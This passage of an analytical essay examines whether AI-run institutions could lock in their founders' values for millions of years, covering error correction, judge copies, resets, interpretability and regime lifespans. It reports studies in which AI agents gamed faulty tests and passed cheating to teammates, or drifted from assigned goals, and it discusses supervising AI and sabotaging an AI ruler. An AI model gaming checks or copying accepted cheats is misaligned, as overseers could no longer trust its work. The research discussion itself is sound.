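Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, extends Arthur's argument to people who hand work to AI systems. Checking an AI's answers takes effort, so a user who finds them good enough most of the time may reasonably stop checking. When enough people do this, shared standards of evidence decline. Hila models this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by not checking, whatever the others do, although all of them would be better off if everyone checked.

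This differs from Arthur's model, where people follow the majority because its choice has become better for them, so if enough people moved to B, the rest would want to follow. In a prisoner's dilemma, each person would still gain by stopping even if everyone went back to checking. Hila therefore looks to institutional norms that commit users to higher standards. Hila also treats such patterns as stable only within limits, since users who run into enough errors may change their habits.

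*The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge* (Mabrok, 2026) argues that doctoral training, peer review and grants all favour established methods, and that AI could strengthen this tendency. It also lists AI among the possible ways out, because AI could explore alternatives that researchers have neglected. The paper is theoretical, so it shows how lock-in to AI might arise but not how common or lasting it would be.

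### Switching costs and active enforcement

A good enough alternative would end any of these arrangements. In the earlier example, once A has 106 users, it is worth at most $1,160 to any buyer. If someone then invents a technology C that is worth $1,200 even to its first user, the next buyer in Arthur's model will choose C.

Switching costs also tend to matter less over time, because people incur them once and the benefits of a better arrangement continue. If a typist lost a month's output learning a new keyboard and then produced 2% more, the typist would make up the loss in about four years. A typist close to retirement might not switch, but a beginner has no old habit to unlearn. Where everyone has to change together, a government can organise the switch, as Sweden's did when it moved traffic from the left side of the road to the right on a single day in 1967. A disaster can remove the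 switching cost, since a country whose power stations have been destroyed has no reason to rebuild the old kind.

Switching costs can therefore plausibly sustain an arrangement for decades or centuries, but they give little reason to expect it to last millions of years. The main exception would be a world where nobody ever found anything much better and no large shocks occurred.

The institution that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe would not depend on such luck, because its AI systems would look for threats and respond to them. An enforcer that wanted to keep A in use could ban C or tax it enough to make A the better buy. A switching cost does not rise as the alternative improves, but the enforcer could raise the tax as C got better. It could also repair damage after a disaster, for instance by restoring lost systems from copies.

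Real regimes usually rely on both. A dictator has police, but many citizens obey partly because they expect everyone else to obey. Pierson's point about using power to gain power also describes deliberate action, even when nobody has a long-term plan. The kind of accident Arthur studied could matter for much longer than we would expect from his model if it determined who became the enforcer. For example, a state with a small, lucky lead in an important technology might use it to secure a position it could defend. The arrangement would then last only as long as its enforcers kept the same goals and the means to pursue them.

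## Can values be stored without error for a billion years?

Enforcers can keep to the same goals for millions of years only if they have a lasting record of those goals. Finnveden and colleagues would keep this record in stored minds, either emulated or specially designed, as well as in writing. They consider this step of their argument solid.

### Storing goals in minds

Suppose the founders of an institution ban weapons of mass destruction, and a thousand years later somebody invents a device that makes a continent's soil barren without directly killing anyone. If the founding text lists only nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, nobody can tell from it whether the founders would have wanted to ban the new device. A stored mind that understood their reasons could answer that question.

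An emulated founder would carry over human goals in great detail, but Finnveden and colleagues see two problems. People partly want things for themselves, so copies of the same founder could come into conflict as each pursued its own happiness. Human values also drift in ways that wouldn't help the institution. They expect designers to have more control over the goals of a new AI system than over those of an emulation, and they expect such systems to arrive first. The AI could learn from talking to the founders and also store a huge amount of data about them to help it predict what they would have thought about later cases.

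Once the founders had died, nobody could check these predictions against their real opinions. If the AI had misunderstood them from the start, perfect storage would preserve the misunderstanding. This matters less for some goals than for others. Finnveden and colleagues point out that a system that stopped every flagrant use of weapons of mass destruction might serve its founders well enough even if it judged some borderline cases differently than they would have. They also accept that some values are unsuited to lock-in, such as the view that values should not be locked in.

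### How error correction works

A computer stores data as bits, each a 0 or a 1, and physical disturbances occasionally flip one. The mathematician John von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, worked out what happens to a memory that nobody corrects. If a bit has a small chance ε of flipping at each step, the probability that it is right after s steps is

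P = ½ + ½(1 − 2ε)ˢ

This starts at 1 and falls towards ½, at which point reading the memory is no better than tossing a coin.

Digital error correction stores extra data that a computer can use to find and repair damage. The simplest method is to keep several copies of each bit and take a majority vote. MacKay's textbook *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms* gives the example of a disk drive that gets 10% of its bits wrong. With three such drives, the vote fails only if at least two of the three copies are wrong, which happens 2.8% of the time. Reducing the error rate to one in 10¹⁵ bits, roughly what a buyer would expect of a good drive, takes about sixty drives.

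Repeating everything is wasteful, however. In the Hamming code, which MacKay describes, a computer adds three check bits to every four bits of data. Each check bit records whether the sum of three particular data bits is odd or even. If one of the seven bits flips, the pattern of failed checks identifies it, and the computer flips it back. Keeping three copies would also protect against a single flip, but it would take twelve bits instead of seven.

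Claude Shannon's noisy-channel theorem gives the limit for all such schemes. Every noisy storage device has a capacity, the amount of data it can reliably hold per bit of storage. Below that capacity, engineers can make the chance of error as small as they like by encoding the data in long enough blocks, without using a larger share of the storage for redundancy. The terrible drive has a capacity of about 0.53, so two could do the work of MacKay's sixty, as Myllymäki and Tirri (2005) point out in their lecture slides, *Three Concepts*. The theorem doesn't explain how to construct the codes, but according to Finnveden and colleagues the best modern ones come close to the limit.

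### Reliable computation

A stored mind also has to run, and early mistakes in a long computation can corrupt later steps. Von Neumann proposed performing each step on several machines and passing on the majority's result. But the parts that count the votes are also unreliable. If each part fails 8% of the time, repeated voting among three machines settles at an error rate of about 10%. If parts fail more than a sixth of the time, the results eventually become random.

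He got around this by carrying each message on a large bundle of wires. The message is "yes" if at least 93% of the wires are active and "no" if at most 7% are. For parts that fail 0.5% of the time, he estimated that a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes would need 14,000 wires per bundle to run for eight hours between errors. That was impractical in 1952. But adding only a quarter more wires, for a total of 17,500 per bundle, would make the machine 1,600 times more reliable.

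Because reliability improves so steeply, very long computations need only a little more redundancy than short ones. Suppose that each extra copy of a step makes a wrong result ten times less likely, so that k copies fail with probability 10⁻ᵏ. A computation of w steps then has at most a 1% chance of going wrong if

w × 10⁻ᵏ = 0.01, or k = log₁₀ w + 2

A computation of a trillion steps needs 14 copies of each step, and one with a trillion times as many steps needs 26. The total work grows from w operations to about w log w, which Finnveden and colleagues consider manageable even for enormous computations. Pippenger (1985), in *On Networks of Noisy Gates*, showed that the increase is often smaller. For almost all (in a technical sense) functions with yes-or-no inputs and outputs, unreliable components multiply the number of parts needed by at most a constant. *Reliable Computation in Computing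 Systems Designed from Unreliable Components* (1968) and a companion paper reached similarly encouraging conclusions about computers whose processors and memories both consist of faulty parts.

These methods depend on two assumptions. The first is that the data are discrete. A computer can restore a damaged bit exactly because the bit must be either 0 or 1, but if a continuous voltage drifts from 0.700 to 0.701, nothing about the new value shows that it is wrong. The need for discrete data should not be a serious obstacle, since almost all AI systems already use discrete numbers, and digital computers can simulate continuous processes as precisely as anyone wants.

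The second assumption is that errors are largely independent, so that damage to one copy doesn't make damage to the others much more likely. This is reasonable for stray bit flips, but not for a meteor hitting the computer, which would destroy every copy inside at once. Von Neumann also assumed that a part's chance of failing never changes, and called this unrealistic.

### The billion-year calculation

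When the paper appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter named Trammell asked how much redundancy would have to be added to a petabyte of data (8 × 10¹⁵ bits) to keep the chance of any error in a billion years below 1%. The amount matters because, with any fixed level of redundancy, an error becomes likely over a long enough period.

Finnveden answered with a deliberately simple scheme. He took an error rate for ordinary computer memory from an online programming forum, which comes to about 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ flips per bit per day. The computer stores several copies of each bit, and once a day it resets every copy to whatever the majority says. An error becomes permanent only if most of the copies of a bit flip on the same day. If the chance of that is q, the bit survives for a billion years with probability

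exp(−q × 365 × 10⁹)

With one copy, q is the error rate and the exponent is about −5.5, so the chance that the bit never flips is about 0.4%. With three copies, any of three pairs could flip together, so q is 3 × (1.5 × 10⁻¹¹)², or about 7 × 10⁻²². With five copies, any of ten sets of three could flip together, so q is 10 × (1.5 × 10⁻¹¹)³, or about 3 × 10⁻³².

| Copies of each bit | Chance that a given bit fails in a billion years | Expected failures in a petabyte |
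|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.6% | Nearly all 8 × 10¹⁵ bits |
| 3 | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2 million |
| 5 | 1.2 × 10⁻²⁰ | 0.0001 |

So five copies keep the whole petabyte intact with a probability of about 99.99%. Finnveden's arithmetic is right apart from a harmless rounding. He put the number of errors with three copies at about a million, but his figures give two million.

Voting inside one computer does not help if an earthquake destroys the computer or somebody deletes the file. Finnveden therefore added complete backups at five sites around the world. He assumed each site has a 0.1% chance of being lost on any given day, or about once in three years, and that the institution replaces it within a day. The chance of losing all five on the same day is 0.001⁵, or 10⁻¹⁵, and the chance of avoiding this for a billion years is about 99.96%. Five copies of each bit at each of five sites require 25 times the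 original storage. The combined risk is about 0.05%, well below Trammell's 1%.

The institution would probably need less storage than this, because simple repetition is an inefficient code and the sites could also correct one another's errors.

### What the calculation leaves out

The error rate came from a casual source, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on it. If the true rate were a thousand times higher, five copies would leave about 100,000 errors, but seven would cut the chance of any error to about 0.5%. Trammell also noted that a billion years may be only a small part of the future. At the original error rate, seven copies at each of six sites, or 42 times the storage, would keep the risk below 0.1% for a trillion years.

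Maintenance matters more, because no code can recover data after the whole medium has decayed. A hard drive left in a vault for a billion years would lose its magnetism, so Finnveden's scheme requires a working civilisation that supplies electricity, replaces old machines and copies the data onto new ones. Gács (1986) made the general point that stored information decays during a computation unless something actively maintains it. With yearly instead of daily resets, five copies would leave about 13 errors in the petabyte. If the resets stopped but the hardware kept working, we should expect the first error after about 400 years.

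The speed of repairs makes a similar difference. If replacing a lost site took a month, each site would have about a 3% chance of being lost in that time, and the institution would lose all five at once about every 3.4 million years. With eight sites, the risk of losing them all at once over a billion years would fall back below 1%.

Extra copies can't fix a failure that affects every site at once. Suppose all the sites run the same copying software, and a fault in it has a one-in-a-trillion chance per day of corrupting every copy. This would happen about once every 2.7 billion years on average, but the data would still have a 31% chance of being lost within a billion years, however many copies there were. The earlier calculation assumes that this risk is zero. An institution could reduce the risk by using different hardware and software at different sites, but multiplying small probabilities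 can't show that no common fault remains.

Finnveden and colleagues argue that large failures are rare and usually noticeable, so the institution could replace damaged sites one at a time. They conclude that only a worldwide catastrophe or intelligent action could destroy all the copies. This seems right for earthquakes and fires. A software fault that spread unnoticed through every backup would also have to count as a worldwide catastrophe, even though it might look like a small mistake at first.

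People who want to prevent lock-in might be able to exploit the same weakness. Formation Research suggests adding random errors to a digital ruler, for example by adding noise to the numbers that determine how an AI system behaves. A majority vote among the copies would remove the noise if it reached only a minority of them, so saboteurs would have to reach most of the copies or disable the voting. Formation Research notes that the noise would probably also make the system worse at its legitimate work.

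### Would redundancy weaken a civilisation?

If a civilisation stored everything 25 times, it would use 96% of its storage for redundant copies. Trammell asked whether this would put it at a disadvantage against rivals that took less care. Finnveden agreed that it would be a serious handicap if every bit needed this protection, but thought that only a few crucial files would, such as the minds of a few decision-makers. If those files made up a thousandth of the civilisation's data, storing them 25 times would increase its total storage by only 2.4%. An ordinary worker AI wouldn't need this protection, since the institution could replace a damaged one from a good copy.

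He also questioned whether carelessness would be an advantage. Random errors might divide a coordinated civilisation into squabbling factions, rather than slowly change its values, and a united enemy could easily conquer them. In that case, even a civilisation that didn't mind its values changing would want to prevent errors. This reply is speculative, but the first one is enough to answer the objection.

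Trammell then asked whether a singleton, which has no rivals, might accept some risk of later value drift in return for, say, ten times as much usable storage now. Finnveden expected a singleton to have so many resources that this trade would rarely be tempting. If more resources soon stopped mattering to it, it could easily spare some to protect its values. If it always wanted more, it would care most about the vast resources in space that it had yet to reach, and would want its values to survive until then. He allowed for exceptions, such as a singleton that cared less about the future simply because it was later.

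### Changes that are not errors

The storage claim does not imply that a digital ruler could preserve its control exactly and forever, though Formation Research accepts the claim and draws that inference. The storage calculation covers only a limited period, and a ruler can have a perfect record of its original goals without continuing to pursue them.

Suppose an institution runs five copies of a stored mind, and all five study a thousand years of new history. They find the same argument persuasive and decide that the founders' ban on some weapon was a mistake. Each computer has worked as designed, and no bit has flipped. A majority vote would not detect the change, because the copies agree.

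If an AI's goals were in a separate file that learning never altered, protecting the file would be enough, as Finnveden noted in the same discussion. But human values seem to be spread through many habits of thought and intuitions, and AI systems may be similar. Learning could then change what an AI wants, even without hardware errors. The original mind would still be in storage, but the institution would have to choose to go back to it.

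## Could an institution run by AI keep to its original goals?

An institution with a perfect record of its founders' values still has to act on them through AI systems that keep learning and whose values might drift. Finnveden and colleagues are less certain about preventing this drift than about storing information or fending off enemies. They see many reasons why AI systems could have more stable values than people, and they know of no credible objection to total stability, but they have no argument that identifies and rules out every possible source of drift. They think it more likely than not that an institution could, in practice, eliminate any internal drift it wanted to.

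This means a sound method probably exists, not that any institution of this kind would have a slightly better than even chance of surviving.

### An easier version of alignment

The institution first needs AI systems that share its goals, though they don't have to be flawless. Finnveden and colleagues call a system aligned if it pursues the goal at least as well as an exceptionally competent and motivated person would, and if its failures are accidents rather than deliberate attempts to undermine the institution. Accidents are much less dangerous than sabotage, because the institution keeps spare copies of everything it needs and its other systems can repair the damage.

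The founders would also face an easier problem than alignment researchers do today. Developers now compete to build the most capable AI, so a safety method that makes a system slow or expensive may lose out to a riskier approach. A dominant institution, meaning one that has uncontested military and economic power and aims to keep it, could settle for human-level systems and ban all other AI. This would let it use very inefficient safety methods, such as studying one system's internal workings for years before using it.

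The AI systems would not need exactly the founders' values, either. If people stay in charge, each generation has to pass its values on to the next, and some are lost every time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each human generation keeps 99% of the founders' values that the previous one held, while an AI captures only 90% at the start but loses nothing afterwards. The AI would be ahead from the eleventh generation onwards. After a thousand years, or about forty generations, people would have kept only 67%. Founders who cared about the distant future might therefore accept an imperfect AI, as long as it lost nothing further.

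Only founders who are already dominant have these advantages. Before they become dominant, they might have to compete with developers who won't wait for a careful solution. Finnveden and colleagues accept that if AGI spreads widely before anyone solves alignment, there may be no time to solve it later. They think this is much more likely than alignment turning out to be impossible. In either case, the result would probably be rule by misaligned AI rather than ordinary human politics.

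In the forum discussion of the paper, Michael Plant found it odd to worry about lock-in by aligned AI when many people warn that alignment will fail. Finnveden replied that even the pessimists tend to think alignment is possible in principle. He quoted Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known pessimists, who wrote that people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future. The pessimists doubt that anyone will have time to learn what that textbook would contain.

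### Why an AI's goals might change

People's values change with starvation, age, social pressure, and new information or arguments. Finnveden and colleagues think people probably have these tendencies because they were useful to their ancestors. People pursue things that tended to go along with reproductive success, rather than deliberately trying to have as many descendants as possible, and which of these things were most useful depended on age and circumstances. If developers could train an AI to aim directly at something very close to the intended goal, there would be much less reason for training to produce goals that change. Developers who understood how training forms goals could then reduce or remove many of the causes of drift in people from the AI.

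New information is harder to deal with, because an AI needs it to act competently, but learning could alter values that are closely connected to the rest of its thinking. Learning can also change the concepts used to state a goal, which researchers call an ontological crisis. For example, an AI with the goal of preventing deaths might discover that one mind can run on two computers and later merge back into one. Its goal hasn't changed, but the AI can't tell from it whether the merger killed somebody.

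### Fresh judges, resets and supervision

Finnveden and colleagues suggest several safeguards, most of which give authority to the AI systems that have changed least since their makers tested them. The highest authority would be a judge, stored as one or more minds. For each unclear case, the institution would start a fresh copy of the judge and tell it only what it needed to know. The copy would have no earlier experience that could have changed its values.

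In a complicated case, however, the judge might need to learn a great deal, and its decision could depend on how someone summarised the facts. The institution could therefore start many copies and give them the evidence and arguments in different orders. The copies could compare their conclusions and advise on how to brief further copies. A majority vote would remove differences that were effectively random.

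The systems doing everyday work would need to want what the judges want and to ask when unsure, but they wouldn't need a deep understanding of the founders' values. For complex goals, the paper tentatively favours this arrangement over one in which each system interprets the values for itself. Supervisors could check a worker's beliefs about what the judges would say by asking the judges. Central rulings would also prevent distant parts of the institution from developing rival interpretations and fighting over them. Several judges could settle their disagreements before issuing a ruling, so that the institution didn't depend on a single mind.

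The institution could frequently reset AI workers to a tested state if their tasks required little memory. An AI engineer that had to think about a design for years couldn't be reset this way, so copies that had spent much less time on the subject would have to approve each new idea. They might not follow all the details, but they could block anything catastrophic. The institution could also test copies in simulated emergencies and use interpretability tools, which show what is happening inside an AI. A supervisor with these tools might notice that a worker's goals had changed without hearing the argument that changed them. These measures could seriously wrong the AI systems if they have moral status.

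Simulating a very long period of experience would take a lot of computation, so testers couldn't check in advance how every system would turn out after centuries of work. Finnveden and colleagues would supervise a system whenever it met a kind of input that nobody had been able to test. They also point out that many human regimes are quite stable even though their staff are far from fully sharing the regime's goals. An institution whose staff began with the right goals should be easier to keep stable. That comparison is encouraging for the first few centuries, but no human regime has lasted long enough to provide evidence about the first million years.

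### Preserving democracy when people can copy themselves

One of the paper's examples is a judge who interprets what "preserving democracy" means. Suppose a country has ten million voters, and its founding text gives every adult one vote. Centuries later, people can copy their minds onto computers. A month before an election, a wealthy citizen makes eleven million copies of herself, and they all intend to vote for her.

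The institution starts a hundred copies of the original judge. Fifty hear first that the copied citizens think and feel like anyone else. The other fifty hear first that one person will be able to decide every future election. If about 45 judges in each group rule that the copied citizens can't each have a vote, the order of the arguments made no difference, and the institution can be fairly confident that the original judge would rule the same way. But suppose 40 judges in the first group would let the copied citizens vote, and only 10 in the second group would. The judges would presumably say that the order shouldn't matter. Finnveden and colleagues treat this dependence on order as a reason to suspect drift.

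Drift would also be a concern if a well-informed judge reached a conclusion that plainly contradicted the founders' stated values, or one that a less-informed copy was confident the founders would have rejected. For instance, the judges might study politics for a century and decide to abolish elections because a computer could now predict everyone's vote. A fresh copy that heard a fair summary of this plan would probably object. It might be right that the judges had drifted, or it might only be missing the reasons that persuaded them. According to the paper, what counts as drift depends on the original goal. The fresh copy should prevail if the founders wanted actual elections, but perhaps not if they wanted whatever best carried out the public's wishes.

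When judges can't agree, the institution can choose an option that is imperfect but clearly not disastrous. Here it might temporarily let all the copies share one vote. But later judges would need to know about this ruling to keep the law consistent. If it was a mistake, each fresh judge would learn the mistake from its briefing, and a long series of such compromises could take the country far from what the founders wanted, even if the original judge were kept unchanged.

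### Stopping philosophy or technology

An institution that was very afraid of drift could go further and design weak AI systems to recognise any argument that kept unsettling its judges and keep everyone else from encountering it. It could also stop investigating any philosophical idea it didn't need and, if it had enough power, prevent everybody else from doing so. Finnveden and colleagues note that even an incoherent set of values might survive this way, because nobody would find the contradiction.

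They don't think purely technological progress is very likely to change an institution's values, but it produces cases the founders never considered. An institution could avoid all such cases by halting technological and social change altogether. The country in the example would have had to do this before anyone learned to copy minds. But a civilisation that stopped too early might be unable to leave Earth before the planet became uninhabitable.

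### Wei Dai's objection

The computer engineer Wei Dai raised a difficulty in the forum discussion in October 2022. Dai's example is a civilisation that has locked in hedonistic utilitarianism, the view that only pleasure and suffering matter, and fills space with "hedonium", matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. An AI then finds an argument for a new design that is supposedly twice as efficient. The argument seems convincing only because of a flaw in how the AI reasons, and the new design actually produces something other than pleasure. AI systems throughout the civilisation have the same flaw, so they all accept the argument.

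The civilisation could try to avoid this by adopting one specific design of hedonium as its goal, but Dai replied that the design might be a bad one and that the AI systems could still make mistakes about how to produce as much of it as possible. For example, a faulty argument might persuade them to bargain with beings elsewhere in the multiverse whom they could never contact. Even a civilisation willing to stop doing philosophy would need a filter that blocked every argument capable of exploiting flaws in the AI systems' reasoning, and Dai didn't see how anyone could design one. Dai hoped that people might one day understand correct reasoning well enough to build AI systems without these flaws, but had no argument that this was feasible.

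Finnveden broadly agreed. If a civilisation wants to keep thinking about its values, it is unclear how reliable its thinking will be, but it can repeat the process under different conditions and have many different people and AI systems review each argument. His best guess was that competent civilisations that cared about getting the right answer would probably succeed, at least where one existed. He was more pessimistic about those strongly attached to their existing views. As for the filter, he suggested being "unreasonably conservative", though he added that this seemed like a bad idea. Under this approach, most AI systems would do only their own narrow jobs, a few would work on technology, and none would do anything that resembled ethics or philosophy.

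Dai was not satisfied, because new technology often raises philosophical questions, such as how to use it safely, so it may be difficult to stop philosophy and keep technology. Dai also doubted that it made sense to discuss whether lock-in was feasible without discussing how much value would be lost. If the only way to achieve lock-in destroyed 99% of the potential value of the universe, knowing that would be more important than knowing lock-in was feasible. Dai then conceded that this objection might be unfair, since other readers might not yet accept that lock-in was feasible even with an extreme loss of value.

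Dai's point about what an institution would lose by giving up philosophy seems right for anyone trying to predict what people will do, but the loss would vary a lot with the goal. An institution that existed only to ban one kind of weapon could give up most philosophy and still do its job, while one meant to bring about the best possible future might fail at nearly all of its purpose, because it would never find out what that future was. The founders with the most ambitious goals would therefore have the most reason to keep doing philosophy, and would be the most exposed to Dai's problem.

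The flawed argument wouldn't necessarily make the future open again, either, because the civilisation might protect its new design as carefully as it had protected the old one. The objection therefore weakens the claim that founders can choose what lasts more than the claim that something could last.

### When AI systems make the same mistake

Voting among judges, like voting among copies of a file, removes only independent errors. If five judges each have an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the majority is wrong about 0.9% of the time, and adding judges would reduce this further.

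But suppose each case also has a 1% chance of exploiting a flaw that every judge shares. Adding more judges then cannot reduce the risk of a serious mistake below 1% per case, and over a hundred cases the institution would have a 63% chance of making at least one.

If an institution faced one such case each century and a single mistake was enough to redirect it, a 90% chance of lasting a million years would again require a risk of about one in 95,000 per case. Testers would have to see about 285,000 independent cases without a failure to be 95% confident that the risk was that low. An institution that could copy its judges might manage this many tests, but the test cases would have to resemble dilemmas that nobody had yet imagined.

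Errors can also spread from one AI to another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming tasks with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The rules forbade tailoring code to the tests and required agents to report the problem if they couldn't complete the task. Among agents working alone, 7% cheated. Other agents worked in teams and could see their teammates' earlier submissions. Of those that saw that an automatic check had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94% cheated too.

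On these figures, voting can fail badly. If five agents each have a 7% chance of cheating and decide independently, a majority will cheat only 0.3% of the time. If they have all seen cheating accepted and each has a 94% chance of cheating, a majority will cheat 99.8% of the time, which is worse than relying on a single agent.

The instructions caused part of the gap between 7% and 94%, since telling agents that code would be accepted if it passed the tests was enough to make many of them cheat. But when Vaid varied only the number of accepted cheats in the record, a single accepted cheat still raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96%. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record still cheated. Supervisors who block a bad decision may therefore also need to keep other systems from seeing it.

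Other results are more encouraging. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw the cheat accepted. In teams whose record didn't label the cheat as accepted, one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. That number fell to 12 when an honest agent posted a warning, and to 2 when there were two warnings. But once the record showed the cheat as accepted, 82% cheated despite warnings. These results suggest that judges should reach their first conclusions separately, and that dissenters should be able to speak before any decision becomes official.

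Using judges of different designs also helps, since some models resisted an error that nearly all copies of another model made. This creates a dilemma for founders who want to store one mind as the permanent standard, because exact copies are the most faithful record of its values but also the most likely to share its flaws.

Vaid's agents were ordinary commercial and open models working on short coding tasks, and nobody had built or selected them to keep their goals for centuries. The experiments are good evidence that AI systems can pass errors to one another, but we can't infer from them how often this would happen in an institution designed to prevent it.

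### Do present-day AI agents keep their goals?

Researchers have begun to measure how well AI agents keep to a goal over a long task. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) gave agents a simulated trading task that sometimes ran to more than 100,000 tokens (words or fragments of words). All the agents tested tended to drift from their goal more when the task was long and required them to adapt, and when they received messages urging them towards a competing goal.

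Newer models drift less, but some continue the drift of an older model they replace. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, told agents to maximise profits over 30 steps while messages pressed them to reduce emissions. An older model, GPT-4o-mini, moved money into low-emission shares, but seven newer models or model versions showed almost no drift. When the newer models took over after GPT-4o-mini had drifted, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further in the same direction. Models that reasoned before acting drifted less, but only GPT-5.1 was consistently resistant across all the settings.

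In a related experiment, agents had to pursue low emissions for a while and then switch to profit. Several of those that took over from GPT-4o-mini recognised that the goal was now profit and put new money into profitable shares, but they didn't sell the low-emission shares they had inherited. Similarly, starting with the right goal may not be enough for a fresh judge who inherits a long series of bad rulings, if those rulings still shape what the judge sees as normal.

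Agents can also drift towards the values they learned in training. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which coding agents did twelve tasks in a row, with an instruction to put one value ahead of another. The study covered three models, with ten runs of each experiment. In one setting, the instruction put speed ahead of security, but the code contained comments in favour of security. GPT-5 mini followed the instruction at first, but broke it in every run by the ninth task. It drifted little when the instruction put security first and the comments favoured speed. Another model, Grok Code Fast 1, stopped protecting privacy under pressure.

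If this pattern holds more widely, founders would do better to train their own values into an AI than to instruct an AI with different values to serve theirs, because the training would then help keep it to their goals. They would, however, depend on having trained it correctly, since later instructions might not be enough to correct a mistake.

The evidence on resets is mixed. In Vaid's experiments, after seeing an accepted cheat, agents cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%, so a nearly complete reset removed most of the effect. By contrast, *Layered Mutability* (2026) describes a test in which researchers edited an agent's description of itself, let the agent build up fifty items of memory, and then restored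 the original description. By one measure, the agent's behaviour was still about 98% as far from the original as before the restoration. The memories may have preserved the change, but the comparison did not isolate them as the cause.

An institution would therefore have to reset an agent's memory as well as its underlying model. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) found that agents can gradually become less reliable as their stored memories change, even if the model stays the same, and that their replies may still look normal. But a judge without memories would have to learn about the world from somebody's summary, which could also contain errors.

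Checking individual agents for drift could also miss a problem in the whole group. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) reports simulated conversations among characters whose values researchers had assigned. On a strict measure, only 1.9% of the characters played by GPT-4o drifted, and 6.4% of those played by Gemma-4-E4B, the least stable model. Yet the mix of values across the simulated society differed systematically from the one the researchers had intended. The drift measure compared each character with its own first two conversations, so it would not have counted a character whose values were wrong from the start. To catch this, an institution would have to compare its systems' behavior with the founders' original specification, not just with the previous year's behavior.

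None of these studies lasted long enough to estimate a rate of drift over centuries. But the improvement between 2025 and 2026 suggests that AI agents needn't drift just because a task is long and somebody is pressing them to change course. Drift caused by what they read from other agents, or from their own past, seems harder to prevent.

### Looking inside an AI

Interpretability could help with all of this, because supervisors who could read a system's goals directly would not have to infer them from its behaviour. By 2022, researchers understood only small parts of neural networks in great detail. Finnveden and colleagues accepted that people could never examine a whole large network that way, but thought that many copies of an AGI might. They considered it more likely than not that an institution willing to make large sacrifices could eventually develop highly transparent AGI.

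Two leading research teams have since moved away from trying to understand networks completely. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explained that their team at Google DeepMind had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more immediate problems. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic, whose interpretability team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety within about 18 months.

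Lindsey said the reason was the growing need for such work. Supervisors now rely partly on reading what a model writes as it reasons, but newer models can solve more problems without writing their reasoning down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better at this than earlier Claude models. The need for monitoring methods that examine a model's internal activity is therefore becoming more urgent.

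These decisions are only weak evidence against the hope expressed in the 2022 paper. Both teams have to keep up with new models that arrive every few months, whereas a dominant institution could stop developing new AI and study one design for a century. But to rule out drift, the institution would have to understand how the system's values would respond to arguments nobody had yet thought of, which goes well beyond knowing whether the system was planning something harmful today.

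## What ended past regimes, and could it end an AI-run one?

An institution whose AI systems never drifted from their goals could still fall to an invasion, a revolt or a natural disaster. States have always faced these dangers, and most have not lasted long.

### How long regimes have lasted

Discover Magazine's *The fall of empires as an exponential distribution* describes Samuel Arbesman's study of how long 41 ancient empires lasted. The mean was 220 years, and the lifespans roughly followed an exponential distribution, as we would expect if an empire had the same chance of collapsing every year, however old it was.

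Ciliberti (2025), in *On the Life Cycle of Empires*, repeated the analysis with 168 empires from the past five thousand years. An empire here is any state that imposed its laws on one or more subordinate territories. The mean lifespan was 298 years and the median 210. The probability that an empire lasted at least t years was close to

P = exp(−t/298)

Under this formula, an empire has a 28.5% chance of falling in any given century and a 3.5% chance of lasting a thousand years. About six of the 168 empires should have lasted that long, and at least five did. Elam in Iran and the Pandyan dynasty in southern India each survived for around 2,000 years, and the Roman Empire, the Byzantine Empire and the Republic of Venice for just over 1,000. The formula gives an empire essentially no chance of lasting a million years. For a 90% chance of lasting that long, its annual risk of collapse would have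 to be about 30,000 times lower than the historical risk.

The risk may not stay constant. *The vulnerability of aging states*, by Marten Scheffer and colleagues, found that the risk rose over the first 200 years and then levelled off, which allowed some states to persist for millennia. The study covered 324 premodern states, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse*. Ciliberti's statistical test found no significant departure from a constant risk, but such a test can miss a modest departure.

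All these figures depend on what counts as the same regime. Elam lasted 1,000 years in Arbesman's data and twice as long in Ciliberti's. Ciliberti also counts every Chinese dynasty as a separate empire, although the position of emperor survived changes of dynasty. Haywood, Khmaladze and Brownrigg, in *Here today, gone tomorrow*, found that half of the reigns of Chinese emperors from 221 BCE to 1911 CE ended within 10 years. Yet the office lasted, with interruptions, for more than 2,100 years, and Confucianism was the official doctrine for much of that time. The imperial office is one of the best precedents for a lasting political order, but it lasted only about 0.2% of a million years.

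Written constitutions have had much shorter lives than empires. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2006), in *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, counted 736 constitutions in independent states since 1789. They measured each one's life from when it came into force until a government suspended or replaced it. The mean lifespan was 14.9 years and the median eight. Constitutions in Western Europe typically lasted 32 years, and those in Africa less than ten.

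However, a constitution can end without much else changing. France has stayed democratic while periodically revising its own. A constitution can also have little effect while in force, as in Mexico, where politics did not match the 1917 constitution until the 1940s. The figures are therefore a poor measure of how long political systems last, but they do show how rarely founders bind their successors with a text. Elkins and colleagues later found, in *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, that social and political crises endanger constitutions, but that some design features can substantially lower the risk.

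These averages would be a good guide to an AI-run institution's prospects only if the things that ended past regimes could still end it. Finnveden and colleagues discuss four of them: foreign intervention, ageing and death, new technology that favours new values, and rebellion. They argue that each could stop being a threat.

### Foreign intervention

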